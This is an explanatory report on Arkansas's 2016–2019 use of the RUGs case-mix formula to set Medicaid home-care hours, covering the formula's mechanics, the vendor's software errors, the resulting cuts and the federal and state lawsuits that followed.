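# The Arkansas Medicaid Home-Care Algorithm, 2016–2019

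## How Arkansas decided home-care hours before and after 2016

Until the end of 2015, a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) decided how many hours of paid help each disabled or elderly person received at home through Medicaid, the health insurance program that the federal government and the states fund for people on low incomes. In January 2016, DHS began setting hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) instead, and close to half of the recipients lost hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit law firm, challenged the change in federal and state court, and DHS moved to another system in 2019.

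ARChoices, the program at issue, pays for home care for adults whose disabilities would qualify them for a nursing home. States must cover nursing-home care for everyone on Medicaid who qualifies for it, but most home care is optional, as Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need* (2025). To offer it, a state usually needs a waiver, which is federal permission to depart from ordinary Medicaid rules. DHS put the average cost of the waiver's services at $8,504 a person, compared with $47,580 for nursing-home services, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a 2017 handout for recipients. The federal government paid 70% of the cost, and the program had room for 8,176 people.

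The main service is attendant care, in which an aide comes to the house to help with bathing, dressing, eating and getting out of bed. DHS awards it in hours per week. Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiffened hands. When she moved from Missouri to Arkansas in 2008, a nurse gave her 56 hours a week. An aide came at eight in the morning to get her out of bed, take her to the bathroom and help with breakfast, came back at lunch, and came again in the evening to help with dinner and put her to bed. Dobbs then stayed where the aide had settled her for the next eleven hours.

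### From a paper form to a formula

Dobbs's 56 hours were the most her program allowed. At the time, Arkansas ran two waivers. Alternatives for Adults with Physical Disabilities (AAPD) served people under 65 and had the 56-hour maximum. ElderChoices served people 65 and over, with an official maximum of 52 hours that was 48 in practice. The Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) notes in its account of the change that attendant care existed only under AAPD, though ElderChoices offered similar services. In both programs, a DHS nurse visited the applicant, asked about 30 questions from a paper form, and decided the number of hours.

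In 2013 DHS replaced the paper form with ArPath, a questionnaire of more than 280 items. It came from interRAI, an international non-profit network of researchers that designs health assessments and licenses them to software vendors. DHS says that it first used ArPath "for determining eligibility only", meaning to establish whether a person needed enough care to be in the program. The nurses still set the hours, but now had far more information.

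The third stage began in January 2016, when DHS merged the two waivers into ARChoices and introduced RUGs. Nurses still visited and asked the ArPath questions, but they no longer had any say in the hours, which software calculated from the answers.

### How RUGs turned answers into hours

RUGs belongs to a family of formulas that researchers call case-mix systems: they sort people into groups whose members tend to use similar amounts of care. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who later became president of interRAI, began developing them for nursing homes in the 1980s. Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman adapted the nursing-home formula in *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care* (2000), using assessments of 804 people who had sought home care in Michigan. This home-care version, RUG-III/HC, has 23 groups, as the Arkansas formula did. The steps below follow the published version.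 (The software in Arkansas had faults in its treatment of diabetes and cerebral palsy, which came out later, in court.)

The nurse first scores the answers. For most everyday tasks the scale runs from 0 to 6, where 0 means independent, 3 means "limited assistance", 4 means "extensive assistance" and 6 means total dependence. Only about 60 of the 280-odd items on the questionnaire affect the result, although *Design Principles for HCBS Case Mix* (James, Fries and colleagues, 2015), a guide for state officials, puts the number at 73.

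The software then checks the person against seven categories, ranked by how much care their members were expected to use, and assigns the highest one that fits.

| Category, from the top | What puts a person there | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Special Rehabilitation | At least 120 minutes a week of physical, occupational or speech therapy | 3 |
| Extensive Services | Feeding through a vein, suctioning, a tracheostomy or a ventilator | 3 |
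| Special Care | Conditions such as multiple sclerosis, quadriplegia or deep pressure ulcers; tube feeding | 2 |
| Clinically Complex | Conditions such as cerebral palsy, pneumonia, paralysis of one side or dehydration | 4 |
| Impaired Cognition | Trouble with memory, decisions or making oneself understood | 3 |
| Behavior Problems | Wandering, hallucinations, verbal or physical abuse | 3 |
| Reduced Physical Functions | Everyone else | 5 |

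In most categories, an index of daily living determines a person's group. It combines the scores for four tasks: moving in bed, getting on and off the toilet, using the toilet, and eating. The index runs from 4 for the most independent people to 15 for the most dependent. In the Reduced Physical Functions category, for instance, people with an index of 11 to 15 form one group, those with 9 or 10 another, and those with 6 to 8 a third. People with 4 or 5 are split again by whether they depend on others for preparing meals, managing medications or using the telephone.

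The index omits bathing and dressing, though they are a large part of what an attendant does. *Comparing the case-mix of frail older people at home* (de Almeida Mello, Cès and colleagues, 2020), a Belgian study of 10,289 older people, found that about a fifth of those living at home in the two lowest groups needed help with daily living, mostly with hygiene and dressing. The designers would argue that a few items can stand in for many because one kind of dependence usually comes with another, but that was not true of these people.

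The algorithm is a fixed set of rules, 16 pages long in the Arkansas version, rather than machine learning. The researchers used statistical software to find good places to split the groups, but the algorithm did not learn from Arkansas cases, and the same answers always led to the same group.

A group is still not a number of hours. What the research supplies is a relative weight for each group: a weight of 2 means that its members use, on average, twice as much care as the average client. Somebody has to decide how much care the average client gets. James and colleagues keep these two parts firmly apart, calling one measurement and the other allocation, and they give the usual way of joining them:

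hours for a group = average hours per person × (weight of the group ÷ average weight)

In their made-up example, the average person has a weight of 1.1 and gets 3.2 hours of care a day. A group with a weight of 0.7 then gets 2.0 hours a day, and a group with a weight of 2.5 gets 7.3. If the state lowers the average from 3.2 hours to 2.4, the same two groups get 1.5 and 5.5 hours. Everyone loses a quarter of their care, even though the ranking of the groups and the science behind it are unchanged.

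Two systems can use the same formula and allot very different amounts of care. *Signs of Inequality?* (van Hout, van Lier and colleagues, 2019) applied RUG-III/HC to home care in six European countries, where a weight of 1 corresponded to about four hours of professional care a week. The top group, with a weight of 5.15, would therefore expect about 21 hours a week, compared with a top allotment of 81 hours in Arkansas.

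In Arkansas, DHS chose the hours for each of the 23 groups. Nobody can check how it chose them, because the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it based them on. This matters more than the complexity of the flowchart, because anyone with patience can follow the published rules to a group, but we don't know whether the hours for that group reflected the research weights, past spending, a budget target or some mixture.

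### One point on one item

Because of the cut-offs between groups, a one-point difference in a single score could change a person's group, and with it her hours. For example, a person with none of the listed conditions falls into Reduced Physical Functions. She eats without help, and the nurse gives her a 3 (limited assistance) for moving in bed, a 3 for using the toilet and a 4 (extensive assistance) for getting on and off it. Suppose, for illustration, that independence adds 1 point to the index, limited assistance 3 and extensive assistance 4. Her index is 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 11, which puts her in the most dependent group of the category. If the nurse had given her a 3 for the last item, her index would be 10 and she would be one group lower.

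Bjorkgren and colleagues found weights of 2.04 and 1.41 for these two groups in Michigan. If a state gave its average client 18 hours a week (again an invented figure, with an average weight of 1), she would get about 37 hours with the 4 and about 25 with the 3. The difference of nearly 50 hours a month depends on whether a nurse judged the help she needs at the toilet to be "extensive" or "limited".

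For some recipients in Arkansas, scoring a 3 instead of a 4 on any one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours a month. Fries did not dispute this, and said that such systems always have people at the margin who pose a problem. He is right, but a state can soften the cutoffs by letting a care manager adjust the result within limits, for example by 5 percent, as James and colleagues mention. *RUG-III-HC Grouping Methodology* (Canadian Institute for Health Information, 2017) calls the formula a "decision-support tool", but in Arkansas its result determined how many hours a recipient got.

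Getting sicker could, in principle, reduce a person's hours. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid attorney who led the challenge to RUGs, said this could happen to someone who caught pneumonia. Fries denied it and said the algorithm accounted for such changes. The Michigan weights are consistent with De Liban's claim. A person with an index of 9 or 10 and no listed condition has a weight of 1.41. Pneumonia moves the same person into the Clinically Complex category, where an index between 6 and 10 has a weight of 1.17. Those averages are based on only 19 and 31 people, too few to be reliable, and they don't show whether the Arkansas table had the same pattern. Still, Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke (2023), in *Resource Utilization Groups in transitional home care*, found something similar among people in Ontario who had just left hospital: care use fell in the expected order within categories, but not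 from one category to the next.

### How well the formula predicts care

Researchers judge a case-mix system by how much of the variation in people's care it explains. In Michigan, RUG-III/HC explained 33.7 percent. *Validation of Resource Utilization Groups version III for Home Care (RUG-III/HC)* (Poss, Hirdes and colleagues, 2008) tested it on 29,921 episodes of care in Ontario, where it explained 37.3 percent. These figures are respectable for the field. The original nursing-home formula explained 38 percent, which its developers considered very good.

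Those figures combine paid and unpaid care, however, counting an hour from a relative or friend at half the value of an aide's. DHS used RUGs to allocate only paid hours. The Ontario figure drops to 20.5 percent for paid care alone, and the Michigan figure to 26.3 percent. Much of the remaining Michigan figure comes from the rehabilitation groups, which are partly circular because people enter them by receiving therapy. Without those groups, Bjorkgren and colleagues could explain only 7 percent of the variation in paid care.

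That last number probably makes the formula look worse than it is. The Michigan clients were getting only about four hours of paid care a week, compared with 30 hours from family and friends, and some did not yet have their services arranged. But even the better figures leave most of the differences between people unexplained, so a formula like this can predict fairly well what a thousand people will use and still be a poor guide to what one of them needs. Poss and colleagues also found more than 56 percent of cases in the bottom category, Reduced Physical Functions, and suggested that future versions do more to distinguish among these people.

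James and colleagues also acknowledge that case mix "measures what is, not what should/could be". The weights describe the care that people with similar scores have usually received, so if that care was too little, the formula will also assign too little.

### Who lost hours

DHS did not regularly keep statistics on how many people had lost hours under RUGs. In a May 2016 review, it found that 47 percent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had their hours cut.

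The new system's maximum of 81 hours a week was higher than the old ceiling of 48 or 56, but as of September 2016 nobody had qualified for it. In November 2016, 158 people, about 2 percent of the program's capacity, were in the group that received 46 hours. Most recipients could get fewer than 40 hours, with more for those who met special criteria such as needing a breathing machine or intravenous feeding, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). So a person who had been at the old ceiling and did not depend on such equipment was almost certain to lose hours.

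Dobbs was one of them. In 2016 an assessor came and asked her familiar questions about how much help she needed in the bathroom, how she managed with eating, and how she was feeling. The assessor typed in the answers and told her that she would now have 32 hours of help a week. This was a 43 percent cut, from eight hours a day to about four and a half, although her condition had not improved. She pleaded with the assessor, but neither of them seemed to understand where the number had come from. She started working out what she could do without, and weighed her trips to church against a clean house.

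DHS did not publish the size of the cuts or increases, so it is unclear how typical a loss of that size was. The 47 percent of recipients who lost hours could have lost anything from an hour a week to half of their care. The only available figures come from people who sought legal help. Within about a year, around 100 recipients had approached Legal Aid of Arkansas, most of whom had been getting 40 hours or more and had lost between 20 and 60 percent. The plaintiffs in the state lawsuit alleged an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. People with small cuts had less reason to seek help, so these figures don't represent all 4,000. They do make it likely that the heaviest losses fell on people with severe disabilities, as Legal Aid concluded. DHS also did not publish how many of the other 53 percent gained hours and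 how many kept the same number, so it is impossible to tell whether the program as a whole was providing more care or less.

The cuts did not have to be so sudden. James and colleagues had published their guide in June 2015, half a year before the switch. Arkansas was one of the five states that took part in the project, and the federal money for it passed through a subcontract with Arkansas. The guide describes how Louisiana brought in case mix without protecting existing clients and then faced many appeals. Maryland, expecting many cuts, set up an exceptions process and set aside money for it. The guide also discusses "grandfathering", or letting current clients keep their hours, and notes that protecting only those who would lose hours raises total costs until they leave the program.

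Fries says that when a state adopts one of his systems, he recommends grandfathering or a gradual change, and some room for human adjustment. He says Arkansas officials did not listen. "What they did was, in my mind, really stupid," he said in the University of Michigan's excerpt of *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

### Why DHS made the switch

DHS defended RUGs by arguing that nurses' decisions had been open to favoritism and arbitrariness. Two people with the same needs might get different hours from different nurses, whereas a formula assigns the same hours to the same answers. A spokesperson said the department had known that some people's hours would change because the new assessment was "much more objective". Officials added that a substantial share of recipients had gained hours.

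DHS also said that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that approves waivers, had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the department would start using an objective tool to allocate attendant care. DHS later argued in court that the waiver required the algorithm. De Liban answered that DHS could simply go back to letting nurses decide.

An expectation of objectivity does not require RUGs, let alone a particular number of hours for each group. Other states used different tools. In Arizona, for example, a case manager went through a list of tasks, each with a range of minutes, and used professional judgment to choose a figure within the range.

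The worry about inconsistent nurses was reasonable in general. Van Hout and colleagues found that home-care organizations in the same country gave quite different amounts of care to people with similar needs; in Germany, 5 of the 11 organizations fell outside the national range. The Michigan data suggest more consistency, since knowing which agency served a client added only three percentage points to what the formula could already explain. Neither study covered Arkansas, where recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of bias among its nurses and no data on the extent of the increases it cited.

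RUGs also removed less judgment than the word "objective" suggests, because the nurse still chose between a 3 and a 4. Before 2016, she could award the hours that seemed right for the person, whatever the exact scores. Afterwards, the scores alone determined the hours, so any inconsistency in scoring directly affected them, and neither she nor the recipient could easily see which answer was responsible.

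From 2013 to the end of 2015, DHS nurses had both filled in ArPath and set the hours for the same people. The department could therefore have checked whether its nurses had been unfair by comparing the hours that different nurses gave to recipients with similar scores. If it ever made this comparison, it did not use the result to defend the switch.

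## Errors in the software and how they became public

The first software error came to light in October 2016, during a three-day trial in federal court in Helena-West Helena. The remaining plaintiff was Ethel Jacobs, a local woman of about 90 with Alzheimer's disease, whose son hired aides for her through ARChoices. An assessment that February had cut her hours from 46 a week to 35, according to Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* (2017). Her former co-plaintiff, Bradley Ledgerwood, has cerebral palsy, and the program paid his parents to look after him. The judge had dismissed him from the case after he won an administrative appeal against a cut from 56 hours to 32.

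Brant Fries, who had developed the formula, testified about how it worked. De Liban asked whether he could use a person's assessment to sort her into a group himself. Fries said he could, given a little time, and looked over Jacobs's scores. His result did not match the software's. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software was using the wrong calculation and that DHS would restore Jacobs's hours.

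De Liban said later that he had wanted to find out which changes between one year's assessment and the next had triggered the cut; he had not been looking for a bug. The check that exposed the error took Fries part of one hearing. In court, De Liban argued that the discovery "almost proves the point of the case", since nobody at DHS had caught the error until Legal Aid sued and spent hundreds of hours on the matter. The judge later awarded $75,780 for 378.9 hours of legal work, half the fee that Legal Aid had asked for, and $8,007.30 for depositions, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*. Those sums cover the whole lawsuit, not just the work on the error.

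### Diabetes

DHS paid an outside vendor, the Center for Information Management, to turn the formula into software. The mistake discussed at the trial was that the vendor had used a version of the formula that didn't account for diabetes. "As far as we knew, we were doing it the right way," said Douglas Zimmer, the company's president. New York used the same version of the formula.

Zimmer's answer is plausible, because more than one version of the formula is in circulation. The home-care formula that Bjorkgren and colleagues published in 2000 does not list diabetes among its conditions, and neither does the Canadian Institute for Health Information's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care (RUG-III-HC) Job Aid* (2017). The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Resource Assessment Process* (2022) also left diabetes out. Under the state's later rule, *Resource Assessment and Allocation Process*,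 which also has 23 groups, a person with diabetes qualifies for the Clinically Complex category. A vendor could therefore follow published rules exactly and still ignore the disease.

In a later report for the state, Fries found that the omission had hurt about 19 percent of recipients, or roughly 1,500 of the some 8,000 people in the program. But he denied that it was an error. He called the choice between the versions a "very, very marginal call" and thought that Arkansas could reasonably keep the one that gave fewer hours, as New York had. Yet in the report he described the more widely used version as a "slightly better" match for Arkansas. He listed as one advantage of switching that it would be "responsive to trial result", since it would bring the plaintiffs' hours close to their previous level.

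Fries may well be right that the two versions predict care almost equally well across a whole program, but that does not help the 19 percent, who lost hours because of a choice that nobody at DHS seems to have known they were making. If officials had compared the versions and picked the less generous one, they could at least have defended the choice.

It is unclear whether DHS ever switched. In December 2017, more than a year after the trial, an official still believed the software was not counting diabetes. That year, Legal Aid of Arkansas gave recipients a handout that listed diabetes among the diagnoses that affected their hours, so some people may have made sure the nurse recorded a condition the software ignored.

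### Cerebral palsy

The second fault was a coding error. The vendor had not properly coded cerebral palsy, which Bjorkgren and colleagues and both Louisiana rules count as a Clinically Complex condition. Zimmer called this "an error on our part". The mistake produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours.

To see how this happens, take a man with cerebral palsy who needs extensive help to move in bed, to get on and off the toilet and to use it, but who eats on his own. With the point values from the earlier example, his index of daily living is 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13. He gets no therapy, uses no medical equipment, and has no other listed condition. Under the published rules, the software would sort him as follows:

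1. It checks Special Rehabilitation, Extensive Services and Special Care, and he fits none of them.
2. It checks Clinically Complex. If it recognizes his cerebral palsy, he stops here, in the group for people with an index of 11 to 15. That group had a weight of 2.60 in Michigan.
3. If it misses the diagnosis, it goes on to Impaired Cognition and Behavior Problems. Neither has a group for anyone with an index above 10, so he cannot stop there.
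4. He ends up in Reduced Physical Functions, which takes everyone who is left. He is again in the group for an index of 11 to 15, but here the weight is 2.04.

If the average client got 18 hours a week (the invented figure used earlier), this client would get about 47 hours with the diagnosis and about 37 without it. The nurse has recorded every answer correctly, so the client could read his whole assessment without finding an error.

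A fall to a lower category does not always mean fewer hours. As in the pneumonia example, the Michigan weights for an index of 9 or 10 are higher in Reduced Physical Functions than in Clinically Complex, so at that level the error would give the same man more hours. Even with an index of 13, he would get more hours if the state used the weights for paid care alone, which were 0.99 in Clinically Complex and 1.58 in Reduced Physical Functions. Those two weights are unreliable because they were based on only 15 and 41 people in Michigan, respectively. They may still help explain why the error in Arkansas lowered hours for most people but not all. Some people would also have stayed in Clinically Complex despite the error, such as someone who also had pneumonia.

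Other states had made similar mistakes. In the mid-2000s, programmers in Colorado put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's public benefits system, and pregnant women were among those who wrongly lost Medicaid. This example comes from the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron and appears in the University of Michigan excerpt.

### Complaints about the design

De Liban also kept a list of what he called "algorithmic absurdities". These came from the questionnaire and the formula, so correcting the vendor's code would not have removed any of them.

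One example concerned an amputee. The questionnaire asks about foot problems, and the assessor had recorded none because the person had no foot. Under Louisiana's later rule, foot problems that limit or prevent walking put a person in the Clinically Complex category, so an answer like that could keep someone out of it. The software would be working as intended, and the nurse could no longer compensate for such an answer by awarding an appropriate number of hours. Fries has not publicly responded to this example.

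Fries did answer the other two. De Liban said that people whose condition had not changed had received wildly different scores from one assessment to the next, and Fries replied that studies suggest this rarely happens. Bjorkgren and colleagues do cite several studies that found the questionnaires reliable. But a questionnaire that is reliable on average can still put many people in the wrong group when one point on one item is enough to move a person to another group. Arkansas would have had to assess a sample of its own recipients twice to settle the matter.

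The last complaint, about pneumonia, was that people could lose hours when their health got worse. Fries denied this too, but it is possible under the published weights.

### Why DHS did not find the errors

Craig Cloud, who directed the DHS division in charge of ARChoices, testified that he did not understand the algorithm and could not explain it. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, high-ranking members of his staff testified to the same, and none of them knew of anyone at DHS who could explain it. The nurses could not explain it either. De Liban recalled them telling recipients, "It's not me; it's the computer." DHS had also lost the data behind its hour values.

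Someone with little expertise could have tested the software by following the flowchart by hand. If the diabetes omission hurt 19 percent of recipients, a random sample of 20 assessments would have had about a 98.5 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.81²⁰). The tester would have needed the version of the rules that counts diabetes, so DHS would first have had to decide which version it wanted. The cerebral palsy error was even easier to catch. DHS could have invented a client for each diagnosis on the list, run them all through the software, and checked where each was placed.

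### The Verge's investigation

Legal Aid's 2017 handout mentioned only that the software and the founder of RUGs had reached different results for one client. Most of the detail about the two faults became public in March 2018, when The Verge published Colin Lecher's investigation, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Lecher had interviewed Zimmer and Fries and seen Fries's report and internal DHS emails.

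Legal Aid had an interest in the coverage, and *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban's own account of the case, describes giving information to journalists as part of the campaign against the algorithm. DHS declined to answer Lecher's questions, citing the lawsuit then under way in state court. Parts of the story, including the accounts of the amputee and the unstable scores, therefore rest on De Liban's word. The two software faults have support beyond his account, because the vendor and Fries both discussed them and DHS officials wrote to each other about the cerebral palsy error.

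Those emails concerned what DHS owed the people it had shortchanged. Officials suggested that recipients who had not appealed their cuts had given up their legal right to contest them. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software problem that DHS itself had not found. Recipients had 30 days to appeal, and those who kept their old hours during the appeal would owe DHS the cost if they lost. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds.

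Eventually one official wrote that "compensating them for that shortcoming feels like the right thing to do" and would "place DHS on the right side of the story".

There is no public sign that DHS ever paid them. Some people got their hours back, but that did not make up for the care they had already missed. Recipients who won an appeal could get back pay for their caregivers, but this did not help anyone who had never appealed. In March 2018 the advocacy group Disability Rights Arkansas was still asking a state court to restore the hours of recipients outside the lawsuit, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Advocates in Arkansas at odds over Medicaid suit*.

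In 2023, DHS agreed to pay $460,000 in a case about ARChoices, but the suit concerned later cuts under the system that replaced RUGs, so the payment did not compensate clients for the software errors. The money went to three clients and to Legal Aid's fees and costs, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). A federal lawsuit was unlikely to secure back payments because the Eleventh Amendment generally prevents federal courts from ordering a state to pay benefits it withheld in the past.

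### Does anyone need to understand the formula?

Fries harshly criticized the way Arkansas introduced RUGs, but he defended the formula's complexity. He agreed that most people could not easily understand it but did not see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said. In his view, a more detailed formula serves the public better, and at some point people have to trust the experts who designed it. He also pointed out that states have limited money for care and that his system gives them a research-backed way to divide it.

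Richard Eppink, the legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, disagreed. Around 2011, Idaho had introduced a home-care formula, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42 percent. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The ACLU's lawsuit revealed that the state had gathered data to build the formula, discarded most of it because it was so flawed, and used the rest anyway. Officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. Eppink concluded that a system too complex to explain to the people it affects is not working as it should.

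Jacobs's family could see that 35 hours of care was too few, but they could not tell whether the number came from the formula itself or from an error in the software. To DHS, the number looked like any other result.

Still, Eppink asks for more than was needed to prevent these particular errors. If one person at DHS had understood the formula and tested the software, the cerebral palsy error could have been caught before it affected any recipient, even if no recipient could follow the flowchart. Explanations to recipients would not necessarily have helped. After the federal ruling, DHS began sending people lists of the items that had changed since their last assessment. Cerebral palsy is lifelong, so the diagnosis would never appear on such a list.

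As another safeguard, Louisiana's rules let a recipient get a larger budget by showing that she needs it to stay out of a nursing home, without first having to find the fault in the calculation. Fries also recommended leaving room for human adjustment. By September 2018, DHS was considering more flexibility for its next system, but said that any change before that system was in place would need approval from CMS, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

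When asked whether interRAI should find a way to explain its formulas to the public, Fries first said, "It's probably something we should do," and compared it to dusting under his bed. He later clarified that he thought whoever puts the system in place should explain it. DHS put the system in place in Arkansas, but nobody there could explain the formula.

### Reception

Critics of the algorithm came from across the political spectrum. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Arizona, published two responses by doctors within three months of Lecher's article. Singer (2018), in *Algorithms Have a Role in Health Care*, compared the Arkansas system to the guidelines that surgeons like himself must follow, and argued that clinicians should be free to depart from both. Feldstein (2018), in *Automating Medical Mayhem*, noted that even the officials who had introduced the algorithm could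 not easily explain the cuts, and warned of "garbage in, garbage out". That phrase fits the amputee's assessment better than the software faults, because in those cases the nurses had entered good information and the program did not use it.

Josh Miller, a Republican state representative who had opposed expanding Medicaid, lost some of his own care hours because of the algorithm. He said he did not want anyone assessed with RUGs "because it sucks", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

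The Association of Health Care Journalists gave Lecher's article third place in its 2018 awards for health policy reporting. Later accounts tended not to distinguish between the two faults. In 2020, The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* attributed both to an inadvertent failure by the vendor and put the number of people who lost hours in the hundreds. Zimmer had conceded only the cerebral palsy error, and by Fries's figure, the diabetes omission alone hurt far more people than that.

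The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, lists the case as incident 110. Its entry describes RUGs as an AI system, with interRAI as the developer and DHS as the deployer. It does not name the Center for Information Management, the company that wrote the faulty code.

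## What the courts decided, and on what grounds

A state judge barred DHS from using RUGs for almost five months in 2018 because the department had not properly announced the change before adopting it. Once DHS had gone through the procedure again, he let it return to the formula. No court ruled that RUGs was inaccurate or unfair, though accounts of the case often say that a court threw out the algorithm. The federal judge who heard the broadest challenge to RUGs rejected that challenge.

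Legal Aid won in both federal and state court on the issue of notice, but the two cases involved different duties. The federal court considered whether DHS had told one woman why it was cutting her hours, while the state court considered whether DHS had told the public that it was about to change how it set everyone's hours.

### Jacobs v. Gillespie

Legal Aid filed the federal suit against Cindy Gillespie, the director of DHS, on May 2, 2016, on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs. Both plaintiffs had also appealed within the department, and those appeals put their cuts on hold. Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. paused the lawsuit on June 14, according to the docket on Justia.

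Ledgerwood won his appeal that month. The hearing officer found that DHS had not adequately explained the cut in writing, so he kept his 56 hours. He therefore had no injury for a federal court to remedy, and Marshall dismissed him from the suit for lack of standing. Jacobs's son, Louis Welch, dropped his mother's appeal so that the suit could continue, Davis reported. In a July 5 order reproduced by Justia, Marshall barred DHS from reducing Jacobs's hours until he had decided the case. He declined to block ArPath or the ARChoices program, so DHS kept using the formula for everyone else.

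The trial ran from October 26 to 28, and Marshall entered judgment on November 1. Constitutional due process requires a state to tell a person why it is cutting a benefit, in enough detail for her to contest the decision. Marshall found that DHS's notice to Jacobs had not done this, and ordered DHS not to reduce her hours until it sent her an adequate explanation.

She lost her claim about what the judgment calls "ascertainable standards", the requirement that an agency award benefits by rules that people can find out, not by whim. Although the state had admitted during the trial that the software had miscalculated her hours, Marshall dismissed the claim with prejudice, which meant that she could not bring it again. He gave his reasons aloud in court, and the written judgment on Justia does not repeat them. One likely difficulty is that RUGs, however hard to understand, was a fixed set of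 written rules, and in that narrow sense was easier to ascertain than a nurse's discretion.

Jacobs had also raised claims about the department's appeal hearings. Marshall dismissed these without prejudice, so they could come back in another case.

The defeat on standards mattered more than the split result suggests. In his July 2017 fee order, reproduced on Justia, Marshall called the standards claim "the core of the case". He cut the requested fee by 30 percent because that claim failed, by 10 percent for the hearing claims, and by another 10 percent for work that looked unnecessary in hindsight. Including deposition costs, the award came to $83,787.30.

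DHS had wanted Marshall to award only a tenth of the fee, arguing that Jacobs would have won her administrative appeal if her son had not dropped it. Ledgerwood's success makes that plausible for Jacobs, but only nine of 196 appeals had succeeded, although some of the others may still have been pending. Marshall did not accept that the lawsuit had achieved little. He wrote that he had required "a substantial renovation and expansion of the notice".

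Jacobs died on November 8, eleven days after Marshall ruled from the bench. Marshall's injunction protected only Jacobs, but it prompted DHS to revamp its notices in general, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*.

DHS could explain in a better notice which scores had changed and still take away the same number of hours. In its 2017 handout, Legal Aid of Arkansas told recipients that the federal case "fixes some issues, but not everything", and that DHS had refused three times to negotiate over the remaining problems of Legal Aid's clients. It advised anyone who could not tell from the notice why they had lost hours to begin their hearing by asking the hearing officer to dismiss the cut. These recipients could win on procedure, but a person with a clear notice had to show that the new hours would not meet their needs. People who appealed within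 ten days were supposed to keep their old hours until the hearing. DHS repeatedly failed to honor this, which led to a later federal suit, Elder v. Gillespie.

### Ledgerwood v. DHS: the restraining order

Ledgerwood had won his appeal because DHS had explained its decision poorly, so DHS could still apply the formula to him at his next annual assessment. On January 26, 2017, he and six other recipients sued DHS in Pulaski County Circuit Court. They argued that the rule introducing RUGs was invalid because DHS had not followed the Arkansas Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how state agencies make rules. If they were right, DHS could not lawfully use the formula to set anyone's hours.

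The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) lists the cuts that the seven described:

| Plaintiff | Main conditions | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours under RUGs | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Louella Jones | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Peggy Sanders | Heart failure, kidney and lung disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
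| Marcus Strope | Partial paralysis from a broken neck | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Winnie Winston | Severe spinal conditions, neuropathy | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | Amputated leg, nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

The average cut for these seven people was 43 percent, a figure that does not apply to the whole program. According to Legal Aid's brief, which used DHS data up to May 1, 2016, 43 percent of all recipients had gained hours, 47 percent had lost hours, and the rest had seen no change. DHS was therefore right that a substantial share of recipients had gained hours, though how much they gained is unknown.

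Judge Wendell Griffen sided with the plaintiffs at a hearing in early February. He barred DHS from changing their hours until a trial he had scheduled for July, according to the Associated Press' *Judge bans Arkansas from changing some services for disabled* (2017). His written order followed on February 7 and protected only the seven plaintiffs. DHS appealed, and the state Supreme Court halted the case in Griffen's court while it considered the appeal, so the July trial did not take place.

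A judge can issue such an order before trial only if the plaintiffs are likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later compensate for. On November 9, 2017, the justices unanimously upheld Griffen on both points. They reviewed only whether he had abused his discretion, and said they would not go further into the merits than that question required.

The evidence of harm came from Jones's testimony and the sworn statements of the other six. Jones could not pay for extra care and had no family or friends nearby. She testified that after her hours fell from 40 to 19, she had to stay in soiled clothing, developed skin irritation, went without food because she could not prepare meals, and became more afraid of falling. The others reported missed treatments, missed turnings in bed and worsening medical conditions. Some had considered moving to a nursing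 home, which ARChoices exists to prevent. These statements are good evidence of how large cuts affected seven severely disabled people, but not of how other recipients fared.

DHS argued that the claims were speculative because they depended on future cuts. Most of the plaintiffs seem to have had their old hours back when they sued, since the opinion gives end dates for most of the reductions. But Jones, one of the plaintiffs, was due for another RUGs assessment within about a week of the hearing. The justices held that there was a real dispute, in part because DHS had already cut the plaintiffs' hours once.

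### Why the public notice was defective

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give people at least 30 days' notice of a new rule and a chance to comment on it. The notice must state the substance of the rule or describe "the subjects and issues involved". A rule is invalid unless the agency has substantially complied with these requirements.

In August 2015 DHS issued a 242-page packet containing the proposed rule. The packet's notice of rulemaking described the merger of the two older programs and an increase in the personal care rate from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter hour. It did not mention RUGs. Craig Cloud, the DHS official in charge of ARChoices, testified that the proposed rule and policy manual did mention RUGs, but he conceded that the notice did not.

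On December 1, three months after the deadline for comments, Cloud wrote to recipients that the name of their program was changing and that they would "continue to receive the same services". Two weeks later DHS asked a legislative subcommittee to approve the rule, again without mentioning RUGs or the new way of setting hours.

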